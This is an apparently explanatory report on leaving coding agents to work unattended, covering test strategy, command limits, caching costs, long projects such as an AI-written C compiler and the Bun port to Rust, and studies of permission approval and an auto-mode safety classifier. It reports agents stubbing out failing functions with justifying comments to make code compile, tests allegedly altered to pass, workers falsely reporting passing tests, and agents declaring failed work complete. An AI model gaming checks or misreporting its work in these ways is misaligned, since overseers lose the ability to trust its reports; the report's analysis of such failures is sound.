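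The evidence for the other explanations is weaker.

| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know the right test command | Transcripts |
| The output is incomplete or unclear | Transcripts |
| The agent can't decide what to change | Transcripts |
| The agent doesn't know how long the tests take | Carlini's observation, without an experiment |
| The result has left the context window | Conjecture |

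Forgetting can't explain many of the repeats that Hu and colleagues found in Claude Code. About 73% came in the step directly after the previous run, and fewer than 2% came ten or more steps later. But these were short tasks, and forgetting could matter much more in a session of several hours, where the harness compacts the conversation many times.

The study also shows why an agent's bill is a poor guide to this problem. Repeated tests accounted for at most 5.4% of the average cost of a task, because the bill depends on tokens and a test run uses few of them. Hu and colleagues didn't measure how long the tests took.

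Telling the agent not to repeat tests may not be enough. Hu and colleagues found nothing in Claude Code's built-in instructions that discourages repeats, so they tried adding rules, including one to run each test command only once for each state of the code. Repeats in Claude Code rose by 13% on one set of tasks and 25% on another. A shorter set of principles written by the researchers reduced repeats in Mini-SWE-Agent by 39% on the first set and 23% on the second. In Claude Code with the same model, repeats fell by 5% on the first set but rose by 46% on the second. These counts typically vary by about 16% between identical runs, so the smaller changes may be chance.

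A more dependable solution is to make the agent run all its tests through a small script. The script can save each result with a fingerprint of the code. If the agent requests the same tests again and the code hasn't changed, the script prints the saved result immediately. It needs an option to force a new run, because some tests fail at random.

### Carlini's fixed samples

Carlini gave his test program a fast option, on by default, that runs a random 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample stays the same for each agent but differs between agents.

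Keeping each agent's sample of tests fixed makes its results comparable from one run to the next. If an agent passes 600 tests, edits a file and then fails two of the same 600, the edit is the likely cause. With a new sample each time, the two failures might be old faults that the previous sample missed. Giving each agent a different sample lets the group cover much more of the suite.

Running a sample of the tests instead of the full suite lets an agent complete many more cycles of editing and testing. If each edit takes five minutes and the full suite takes 50, the agent can complete six cycles in six hours. A 10% sample takes about five minutes, which allows 36 cycles, and a 1% sample takes 30 seconds, which allows 65.

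These figures hold only if the run time falls in proportion to the number of tests. If the 50 minutes include ten minutes of compiling before the first test starts, a 10% sample takes 14 minutes and six hours hold only 18 cycles. It helps to check how long the suite takes to run a single test before choosing a sample size.

A smaller sample also misses more faults. If a fault breaks k tests, each agent samples a share s of the suite, and n agents have independent samples, the chance that at least one of them sees a failure is approximately

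P = 1 − (1 − s)^(kn)

| Tests the fault breaks | One agent, 10% | 16 agents, 10% | One agent, 1% | 16 agents, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 81% | 1% | 15% |
| 10 | 65% | Over 99.9% | 10% | 80% |
| 50 | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | 39% | Over 99.9% |

Running 1% of the tests instead of 10% allows less than twice as many cycles, but makes one agent ten times less likely to notice a fault that breaks a single test. The 1% sample is therefore useful mainly for catching gross errors, such as a change that stops the whole compiler from working.

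Carlini writes that the agents still cover all the files between them. If each of 16 agents ran a 10% sample that never changed, together they would miss about 19% of the individual tests, and with 1% samples they would miss 85%. Dividing the suite into ten separate parts and giving each part to at least one agent would cover every test at the same speed as the 10% samples.

The figures for 16 agents also describe what happens after the agents share their work. An agent that breaks one test has only a 10% chance of noticing before it passes the change on. The other agents may then see the failure, but they first have to work out that they didn't cause it.

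Carlini also changed what the tests print. The program reports progress only occasionally, to avoid filling the context window, and writes the details to log files. It puts each error on one line with the word ERROR and the reason, so an agent can find it with a simple search. It also calculates the totals so that the agent doesn't have to. Carlini doesn't compare the agents' work with and without these measures, so the time they saved is unknown.

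### When the full suite still has to run

A sample of the tests is enough to decide whether to continue with an edit, but not whether the work is finished. A single agent with a fixed 10% sample misses nine out of ten faults that break only one test, however many times it runs the sample.

The full suite should therefore run before an agent's changes go into the shared version, after a change to code that many parts of the program use, and at the end of the night. It should also run at least once while there is still time to fix any failures. In the six-hour example, one full run in the middle and one at the end take 100 minutes. The other 260 minutes leave time for 26 cycles with the 10% sample, more than four times as many as with the full suite alone.

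Near the end of Carlini's project, Claude often broke existing features while adding new ones, so he added a stricter automatic check to keep such changes out of the shared code.

### Running only the relevant tests

The agent can run only the tests that depend on the files it has changed, instead of a random sample. If it has edited the code that reads dates, for example, it can usually leave the tests for printing invoices until later.

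An agent that isn't told which tests to run may run far more than it needs. In an example from *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a user asked whether the tests passed but didn't say which ones. The agent ran the broadest command it could find, which also tried to load optional modules whose software wasn't installed, and reported 86 errors. One test file would have answered the question. The run took only 44.6 seconds, but the same choice in a larger project could take an hour.

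CodeGraph, a tool that maps how parts of a program depend on each other, can list the test files that cover a given source file. When Hu and colleagues gave it to their agents, Claude Code never used it to ask what a change would affect, and such questions made up at most 2.6% of Mini-SWE-Agent's queries. The instructions presented CodeGraph mainly as a way to find and read code, so a user who wants an agent to choose tests with it should say so explicitly.

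However, a map made from the code can miss other connections. If two modules share a database table or a settings file, a change in one can break the other even though the map shows no link between them. A random sample might catch such a fault, so the two methods work well together.

Monperrus suggests printing each command's duration after it finishes, which adds almost no overhead. A message such as "The last full run took 50 minutes" is most useful before the agent starts another full run, so the test script can print it at the start as well. TicToc showed that models can still fail to account for the time, so a printed duration works better alongside a fast default than in place of one.

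### Time limits and lost output

Claude Code limits each command to two minutes by default, and the model can request up to ten, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. Users can change both limits. A command that reaches its limit normally keeps running in the background, and the model receives a notice and the location of the output file.

Claude Code instead stops a command at the limit if it starts with "sleep", uses the version-control program git anywhere, or is a combined command that Claude Code can't fully analyse. If an agent puts a 50-minute test suite and a git command on the same line, Claude Code will stop the tests after ten minutes at most under the default settings, however often the agent retries.

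Moving a command to the background doesn't help if the test program has frozen, because it keeps running there. The test script should therefore set its own time limit, for example twice the usual duration. A limit that is too short is worse than none, since a 50-minute suite stopped after 45 minutes never produces a complete result.

In Claude Code's non-interactive mode, which scripts use, background commands end shortly after the agent gives its final result. If the agent starts the full test suite in the background, reports that the tests are running and stops, there will be no test results in the morning. The prompt should include an instruction to wait for the test results before finishing.

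Claude Code also passes on less of the output when a command fails. If a successful command produces more than about 30,000 characters, the model gets a file it can search. The limit for a failed command is about 10,000 characters, beyond which the model gets only the beginning and end of the output, with no file. A test suite with failing tests normally counts as a failed command, so the agent can lose the middle of the log when it needs it. Rerunning the suite is then reasonable if the agent hasn't saved the log.

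A common way to save the log is to send the output through a program called tee, which both displays it and writes it to a file. By default, the shell then returns tee's exit status instead of the test suite's, so a failing suite can look like a passing one. People often fix this by adding a short expression to the end of the line, but Anthropic gives that expression as an example of something Claude Code can't analyse, so Claude Code stops the command at the time limit. Putting the whole procedure into a script avoids both problems, because the agent then runs one simple command.

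An agent can also misread incomplete output without running anything again. Sonthalia and colleagues report a run in which a tool showed the first 49 lines of a file with millions of entries, with a warning that there were more. The agent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ignored the warning, gave 49 entries as its answer and declared the job complete.

### Polling or waiting for a message

Once the tests are running in the background, the agent can poll them, which means checking repeatedly until they end. In Codex, a single check on a background command can wait up to five minutes by default, according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*. A 50-minute suite then needs at least ten checks, and each one is another call to the model.

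In April, Anthropic (2026) added a Monitor tool to Claude Code that runs a command in the background and sends each line of output to the model as it appears, so the agent doesn't need to check for output with a loop of sleep commands. A suite that prints a line for each of 6,000 tests would send 6,000 messages, so the script should print only failures and the final result. The tool isn't available through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, or when the user has turned off telemetry.

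The agent can work on something else while it waits. If it edits files that the tests are using, though, the result may reflect a mixture of old and new code. Running the tests on a separate copy prevents this, but it uses more disk space and the result is up to 50 minutes behind the current version.

### What waiting does to the price of the next call

A long wait can make the next model call more expensive, because the provider charges much less for the part of the conversation that is still in its cache. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives five minutes as the default cache lifetime for programmers who call its models directly. Each use renews the five minutes for free, but they start when the request begins. If the model takes four minutes to respond, the tests have only about one minute to finish before the cache expires.

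A one-hour cache is available at a higher price. Claude Code's cache lasts an hour, according to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, so it would expire before a 70-minute test suite finished.

Anthropic's listed prices per million tokens for Claude Fable 5 are $1 to read from the cache, $12.50 to store text there for five minutes, and $20 to store it for an hour. The table applies these prices to an agent with a 200,000-token conversation that waits 50 minutes for its tests. It leaves out the few tokens that each check adds.

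| How the agent waits | Model calls | Cost of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every minute | 50 | $10.00 |
| Checks every four minutes, which keeps the five-minute cache alive | 13 | $2.60 |
| Makes one call at the end, after the five-minute cache has expired | 1 | $2.50 |
| Makes one call at the end, with a one-hour cache | 1 | $0.20 |

Checking every few minutes to keep the cache alive saves money on short waits, but by 50 minutes it costs as much as letting the cache expire. The one-hour cache adds $1.50 to the price of storing this conversation and saves $2.30 on the first long wait. Starting a new session from written notes also reduces the cost, because the next call then contains a few thousand tokens instead of 200,000.

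The cache can also affect how large a sample to run. A 10% sample takes five minutes, so a five-minute cache would expire in every cycle. Reloading the same 200,000-token conversation over 36 cycles would cost $90, compared with about $7 if it stayed in the cache. An 8% sample takes four minutes and would usually finish before the cache expires, provided the response that starts it takes less than a minute.

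## Projects that ran for days and what they produced

An agent eventually ends its turn, even with well-designed tests, so a job that takes days needs something to restart the agent. Carlini used a script of a few lines to do this for his C compiler. Anthropic published the compiler's code, so outsiders could check what two weeks of mostly unsupervised work had produced.

### Nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks

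Carlini wanted Claude Opus 4.6, working from scratch and without internet access, to write a C compiler that could build the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system). A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor.

His script ran an endless loop that started a Claude Code session with a file of instructions, waited for the session to end, and started another with the same file. The instructions were to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of the work, choose what to do next and carry on until the result was perfect. The loop continued when an agent ended its session, but one agent accidentally ran a command that killed both itself and the loop.

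Each session began in a fresh container (an isolated working environment) with no memory of earlier sessions, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress files and update them often. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

With 16 agents on one project, two could easily pick the same task. To prevent this, each agent first claimed a task by adding a small text file, called a lock, to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git accepted only the first claim and the second agent had to choose another. After finishing, the agent merged its work with the others' changes and deleted the lock. No agent was in charge, and each usually took the next most obvious problem. Carlini also gave a few agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code, criticising the design or writing documentation.

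If all 16 agents ran around the clock for two weeks, they worked for 5,376 hours in total. That averages about 2.7 hours for each of the nearly 2,000 sessions, or less if some agents were idle. The project cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. Because the work was split into so many sessions, no agent had to keep track of two weeks of it in its context window.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He looked for good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, watched for Claude's mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Nobody approved the agents' individual steps, but Carlini, a specialist, was improving their feedback while they worked.

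### When every agent is stuck on the same bug

Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small program, such as the database SQLite. But because the kernel is one large program, every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

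Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled its share correctly. If it didn't, the program could narrow down the fault by recompiling some of that share with GCC.

Suppose Claude's compiler compiles 200 of the kernel's files and the kernel fails. GCC then recompiles 100 of them, chosen at random. If the kernel now works, the fault is among those 100, and if it still fails, there is a fault among the other 100. Halving the group about eight times leaves a single file. Because the selection is random, different agents find faults in different files and can work in parallel again. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler compiled two particular files together, so the agents also had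 to search for pairs.

This method requires a program that already does the job correctly. People porting a program can compare the new version with the old one, but people building something new rarely have such a program.

### What outsiders found in the compiler

The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code. Carlini reports that the compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processors and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. He also says that even with every optimisation on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with every optimisation off. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still unreliable, so he used GCC's for his demonstration.

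The compiler also relies on GCC for a small piece of code that starts Linux on x86 processors. Linux limits this code to 32 kilobytes, and Claude's version took more than 60. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and fixes often broke something that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities.

A few days later, *CCC vs GCC* (2026) tested the compiler independently. The compiler processed all 2,844 C files in a standard version of the kernel without an error, but the linker then reported 40,784 errors and produced no kernel. The tester traced these errors to faulty entries that Claude's compiler had written into its output. The test apparently used the project's own assembler for the C files, while Carlini's demonstration used GCC's, which may be why his build worked and this one failed.

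The tester also used both compilers to build SQLite and ran 42 database operations on each version. The version from Claude's compiler gave correct results but took two hours and six minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds for the version from GCC without optimisation. The slowdown was much greater for some operations than for others.

| Operation | GCC, no optimisation | Claude's compiler | Times slower |
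|---|---|---|---|
| Insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 seconds | 0.113 seconds | 1.7 |
| Group and sort rows | 1.2 seconds | 8.4 seconds | 6.9 |
| Combine two tables and group the result | 0.002 seconds | 52.5 seconds | 26,235 |
| Find rows with no match in a second table | 0.047 seconds | 7,432 seconds | 158,129 |

The last operation took about 98% of the two hours. Without it, SQLite built with the compiler would have been roughly 10 to 15 times slower than the GCC build, instead of 737 times slower.

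In the worst case, the versions of SQLite built by Claude's compiler and by GCC probably took different routes to the same answer. For example, one may have looked up each value while the other searched the whole table. If so, Claude's compiler changed how SQLite works in a way that checking the answers would not reveal. *CCC vs GCC* instead attributes the slowdown to each step taking about four times as long, the larger program adding another factor of two or three, and the effect building up over a billion steps. But the first two factors multiply to at most about 12, and repeating the steps doesn't increase that ratio. GCC's version also can't have gone through a billion steps, because it would have needed to do more than 20 billion a second.

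Other faults were easier to find. Within hours of the release, a user reported that the example program in the project's instructions didn't compile on a new installation of Fedora or Ubuntu, because the compiler looked for some standard files in the wrong place. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, written by an experienced compiler writer, found that the compiler handled rare features of C well but accepted many programs that the language forbids. The source also contained code for one common optimisation that had no effect in a few tests. A test suite of valid programs with known answers would miss both problems.

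Lattner (2026), who created the compiler Clang, comes to a similar view in *The Claude C Compiler* after reading the code. He calls Claude's compiler a "competent textbook implementation", like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He is impressed that the design is coherent across the whole system, but several choices suggest to him that Claude was trying to pass tests rather than build something general. He therefore doubts that the compiler will do well on programs unlike those in its test suite.

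### Moving Bun to another language

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a larger and more closely supervised project. Bun is a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, and Claude Code runs on it. Sumner had built Bun in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing this kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the project looking good.

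The port took 11 days in May 2026. Before any agent translated a file, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and had it save the rules. Agents then worked out when the program should release each piece of data and recorded that too. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

He used about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that hand out work to many agents. In a typical loop, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers worked in separate context windows and didn't see the writer's reasoning. They caught bugs in plausible code that compiled without errors, including one that would have released the same memory twice. At the busiest times, 64 agents were working at once.

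Two minutes into the full translation, agents began running git commands that hid or erased one another's unfinished work. A separate copy of the project for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies.

Later, when the goal was to make everything compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify them. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

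He also kept individual agents from running slow commands. The agents translated all the files without compiling any of them, at a peak of 1,300 lines a minute, and at first none of the code worked. The Rust compiler then ran on one part of the project at a time and saved its errors to a file. It found about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Running the compiler once for many agents avoided the repeated waiting that a slow test suite can cause.

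The agents then worked through the failing tests. In the two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms and he had checked that the tests were really running. On Linux, the suite makes nearly 1.4 million individual checks.

The original program had 535,496 lines, and the port added about a million. At list prices, the tokens would have cost around $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and he says Bun would never have spent that year on a port.

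For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the workflows, read their output and had Claude change the loops when something went wrong. The port is therefore good evidence of what one engineer can direct agents to do, but not of what agents can do unsupervised.

### What Bun's tests missed

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, challenges Sumner's decision to trust the test suite to catch the bugs in a million new lines of code when it had missed so many in the old version.

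Part of the answer is that the suite only had to detect differences between two versions of the same program in the port, and a bug that both versions shared didn't make the port a failure. But Kelley is right that a test suite can detect only the differences it covers. By July, people had found 19 things that worked in the Zig version but not in the Rust one, all of which Bun has since fixed.

One bug came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. While checking a result, the line also added a file to a list. Zig always runs code of this kind, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so the feature worked for Bun's developers but failed for some users. Another bug came from an agent writing 64 as a temporary value where the original used 2,048. This lowered a limit on the number of file names enough that real projects reached it.

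Kelley also calls the million lines unreviewed. Sumner replies in effect that two agents reviewed every line before it went in, and that he read a lot of the code himself. He can't have read all of it, since reading a million lines in 11 days would mean reading more than 60 lines a minute, day and night.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports another complaint, that someone had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests, which doesn't rule out edits. Some edits would have been reasonable. For example, one test expected Bun to give an error on input nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust version used less memory and could read it. Someone would have to check each changed test to settle the matter.

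Rust's protection was also incomplete at first. Within two days of the merge, according to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), someone reported that a function marked as safe could leave the program pointing to memory it had already released. A week after the merge, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 places marked "unsafe", where programmers must ensure for themselves that memory is used correctly. Some are unavoidable because Bun uses C and C++ libraries, but the audit found that many carried over from Zig could be replaced.

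Bun (2026) released its first stable Rust version on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. That was about nine times as long as the port itself took. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists the release dates that the developers missed, beginning with 7 July. The release also contained many new features and fixes, so it isn't clear how much of the delay came from the port.

However, there is good evidence that the port works. Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which suggests that the port was already running on a very large number of computers. Prisma, which hosts applications built on Bun, tested the port on problems it had encountered with the old version. When a program repeatedly read the same stored file, the old version exceeded 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 reads, while the port stayed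 at or below about 118 megabytes through 4,096 reads.

The old version also stopped answering database requests after Prisma paused and restarted a machine, while the new one recovered. These tests matter more than another pass of Bun's own test suite because Prisma based them on failures in its own service. Prisma chose the port for its public beta before the stable release, though it says people still need to audit the unsafe code.

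### A port that ran overnight

Most projects don't have a test suite as large as Bun's, or one that works for both the old and the new language. Anthropic (2026) describes how Krieger, who co-leads one of its teams, ported an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios in both versions and compared the output, and any difference counted as a bug.

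Krieger also ran the whole port three times, revising the rules and throwing away the code between runs, and kept only the third version. This makes sense when agents can redo the work in hours, because a better rule improves every file instead of just the one someone would have repaired by hand.

Claude then designed a larger set of tests. For four nights in a row, it ran them without supervision, fixed what failed and tested again. This is the closest of these projects to what most people mean by leaving an agent to work overnight. Anthropic says the tests uncovered small faults that a list of scenarios would have missed, but doesn't say how many. No outsider appears to have tested the tool.

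Before a port begins, Anthropic recommends checking that the original program passes the tests and that a deliberately broken copy fails them. It also recommends using a script to work out which files remain, based on which translated files exist. An interrupted run can then resume from the right place even if an agent didn't update its progress notes. The script doesn't check whether a translated file is correct, so the tests are still needed for that.

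### Eight repositories, five times a day

A much more ordinary setup may be more useful to most developers. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a small Mac that starts a Claude Code session every five hours from 01:05 to 21:05 each day. The sessions work on eight of his projects, including his blog, several small sites and three larger web applications.

The main agent works through a fixed list of priorities:

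1. Repair any project whose main version is failing its tests.
2. Fix proposed changes that are failing theirs.
3. Respond to Holloran's comments on earlier changes.
4. Take on new requests, the most urgent first.
5. Look for possible improvements.

It hands each task to a worker agent, along with a short description and a fresh copy of the project. The worker runs the project's checks and sends its changes to a separate agent for review. The worker must fix whatever the reviewer finds and resubmit the changes until the reviewer replies "No issues found".

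The change goes to Holloran as a pull request once every automatic check has passed. The agents use an account that can propose changes but can't approve or merge them. When a task needs a decision only he can make, the main agent writes the question in a file under a fixed number and moves on to other work.

In one run in November, the agents opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 within a few hours. He doesn't give the merge rate for the whole five months, and he mentions this run because its volume surprised him, so it was probably better than usual. The merges also show only that the changes looked right to him at the time, and some may have caused trouble later.

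Restarting every few hours limits the damage a bad run can do. If a session fails at 01:05, the next one begins at 06:05 with the projects in whatever state they are in. The main agent has written 98 notes for later sessions about things that went wrong. Some of them correct earlier notes, including two mistaken rules about when to ignore a failing test. A mistaken note can spread its error to every later session, so a person should read the notes now and then.

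### Finished work that experts rejected

Compilers and ports suit runs that last days because a program can check most of the result, which isn't true of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents worked on open research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

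Two cases can't establish how often this happens, and researchers may be hard to please when they already have their own answer to a question. But this failure differs from a compiler producing slow code, because an experiment can run without errors and still not answer the question, and no test suite would detect that. Restarting the agents for another week wouldn't necessarily help, because they would have no way to tell whether the new result was better.

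### Do long runs succeed only because nobody notices the failures?

Gorman (2026), who trains software developers, thinks that most claims of success are mistaken. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy*, he argues that when agents really have worked for hours or days without help, they haven't done the work reliably. In what he calls silent failing, they declare success on a task that failed and build the next tasks on top of the error.

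His evidence comes partly from his own experience with mutation testing, in which a program makes small deliberate changes to the code to see whether any test fails. If none does, the code may already contain faults that the tests don't detect. He says the testing usually shows a high probability that the code is broken without its owners realising.

Gorman also cites two well-known experiments, Anthropic's compiler and Cursor's web browser, and says neither worked. Cursor's experiment, from January 2026, divided its agents into planners and workers, while Carlini let each agent on the compiler choose its own tasks. Gorman doesn't describe any test of the browser, so his remark isn't enough to judge it by.

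The compiler compiled every C file in the kernel test and produced a version of SQLite that gave correct answers, so "didn't work" is too strong. Many of its failures weren't silent either, since Carlini described the slow output and the unreliable linker when he announced it. But outsiders found faults that the tests had missed, such as the optimisation that did nothing and the database search that took two hours, and these are the kind of failures Gorman means.

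The Bun port fits Gorman's description only at first. Agents had failed silently by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and if nobody had noticed, later work would have relied on code that did nothing. Sumner noticed and changed the reviewers' instructions. The number of failing test files then fell towards zero, whereas Gorman would expect it to rise if errors kept compounding. Nineteen faults still got through, but the program works well enough for Prisma to run its customers' applications on it.

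Sumner was watching the port, so Gorman could fairly reply that it isn't an example of autonomy. He could say the same of Holloran's work, since Holloran approves every change. Holloran plans to write about workers that reported that tests passed when the automatic checks showed otherwise, which suggests that his agents also fail silently and that his checks catch some of those failures. Krieger's four nights come closest to a counterexample, but only Anthropic has described them.

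These cases therefore don't refute Gorman's claim that nobody has corroborated evidence of *reliable* long autonomy, but they also don't show that nobody ever will, as he suggests. According to Carlini, Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. In a project of the same kind, Opus 4.6 could write one that did both. That is a large change between two successive models, even though the newer compiler still had serious faults.

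The cases also suggest that whether someone watches an agent matters less than Gorman implies. Sumner didn't read most of the code, and Carlini didn't approve individual changes, but both looked for recurring mistakes and changed the tests or instructions to catch them. Before an overnight job, someone can do a small version of this by breaking a copy of the program in five or ten places and running the tests. If the tests miss half of those faults, they will probably miss many of the agent's too.

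## Supervision, cost and damage in unattended runs

Carlini and Sumner spent much of their projects looking for mistakes their agents kept making. People with less time still have to decide how closely to supervise a run.

| Method | Person's time during an eight-hour run | How far a mistake can get |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | All of it | One step, if the person notices |
| Watching and interrupting | Most of it | A few minutes of work |
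| Checking every two hours | Three short checks | Up to two hours of work |
| Reviewing at the end | None | Up to eight hours of work |

The first row looks safest, but people turn out to be bad at it.

### Approving each step

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every command and file change by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The three-hour turn in the earlier example contained 89 commands. A person approving each one would make a decision about every two minutes, or nearly 240 in eight hours at that rate.

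Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That could just mean that 97% of the commands were harmless, so a controlled test is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

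Anthropic then tried the same commands in auto mode, where a separate classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published counts imply that 110 dangerous commands got past both the tester and the classifier.

The testers had no project of their own to protect, so developers might be more careful with real code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode wrongly blocked about 0.4% of harmless actions in real use, but the company doesn't give that figure for this test. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he points to the 11% it missed and wants independent confirmation of the results. If an agent attempted ten harmful commands over several months, and auto mode had an 89% chance of blocking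 each one, it would have a 31% chance of blocking all ten.

Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own setting, and nobody graded the sessions that weren't flagged, so these figures don't show how often either setting leads to harm overall.

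Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. It can still leave an overnight run waiting, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. A daytime trial run is a good way to find out which necessary commands the classifier blocks.

### Letting the agent run and stepping in

Experienced users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, published before auto mode became the default, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

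Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this explanation, but they don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more human input.

They may also have been different from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day, so many casual users don't appear at that end of the chart.

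The reasons for stopping are more useful for planning an unattended run. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns into groups. The most common groups are below.

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To add missing technical information or correct it | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
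| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| They changed the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

A user can deal with many of these problems in advance by stating in the instructions which approach to prefer and what the agent may do without asking, and by running a short trial to check that it has the access it needs. But nobody is there to correct the agent during an unattended run, so if it gets stuck, it will stay stuck unless something outside it ends the run.

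Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This is some evidence that it recognises difficulty, but Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent has no reason to ask about an instruction it has confidently misread.

Interventions at Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but this figure has a similar limit. People intervene only when they notice a problem or want a change, so the number could fall because the agent makes fewer mistakes or because people watch less closely. Success on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which favours the first explanation, but Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, and neither figure measures accidents.

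An average of 3.3 interventions per session also doesn't show how many sessions needed no help. If interventions occurred at random, only about 4% of sessions would have had none. They probably cluster in difficult sessions, which would make the true share with none higher. OpenAI found that more than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention, which is closer to what someone running an agent overnight needs to know.

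### What a run costs

In an average session on the C compiler, the agent read about a million tokens and wrote about 70,000. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time and report what those runs cost at list prices.

| Work | Total cost | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, Claude Opus 4.6 | Just under $20,000 | Nearly 2,000 sessions | About $10 |
| AgentTime, GPT-5.6 Sol | About $3,000 | 666 runs | $4.50 |
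| AgentTime, Fable 5.1 | About $9,000 | 666 runs | $13.50 |
| AgentTime, GPT-6 Astra | About $12,000 | 666 runs | $18 |

The AgentTime averages combine requests of about a minute with requests of up to 60 hours, so the $18 average doesn't show what a night's work would cost. Each agent's requests totaled more than 600 hours, which gives at most about $5 per requested hour for Sol, $15 for Fable and $20 for Astra. Astra usually worked for about as long as it was asked to, so eight hours might cost up to $160. Fable's cost per hour worked is harder to estimate because Fable often stopped early or ran over.

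If Carlini's 16 agents worked around the clock, they cost only about $3.70 an hour each. The choice of models explains only part of the difference. The AgentTime agents also used maximum reasoning effort, and an agent uses almost no tokens while it waits for a long test run. A price per hour from one project can therefore be badly wrong for another.

Small costs add up when many people start long runs. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike says he discovered that his startup was spending $10,000 a week, enough to hire a good engineer. Uber limited employees to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Willison (2026). That limit would cover nine nights a month with Astra at $160 a night.

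### A stuck agent at night

Suppose an agent gets stuck at 23:00 with a 200,000-token conversation and repeats the same failing command once a minute until 7:00. At the Fable 5 prices used earlier, reading the conversation from the cache costs $0.20 each time, so 480 calls cost $96 plus the price of the model's output. A slower loop can cost more, because if the command takes six minutes and the cache expires after five, each of the 80 calls costs $2.50, for a total of $200. Sixteen agents stuck on the same bug, as in Carlini's project, would cost 16 times as much.

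The Production Agent's *The budget gate is the seatbelt* describes a real case in which an agent kept calling the same tool at 2 a.m., with each call costing slightly more than the last. No alarm went off because there was no error. The agent's spending cap stopped it after 40 minutes, and without the cap it would have continued until morning.

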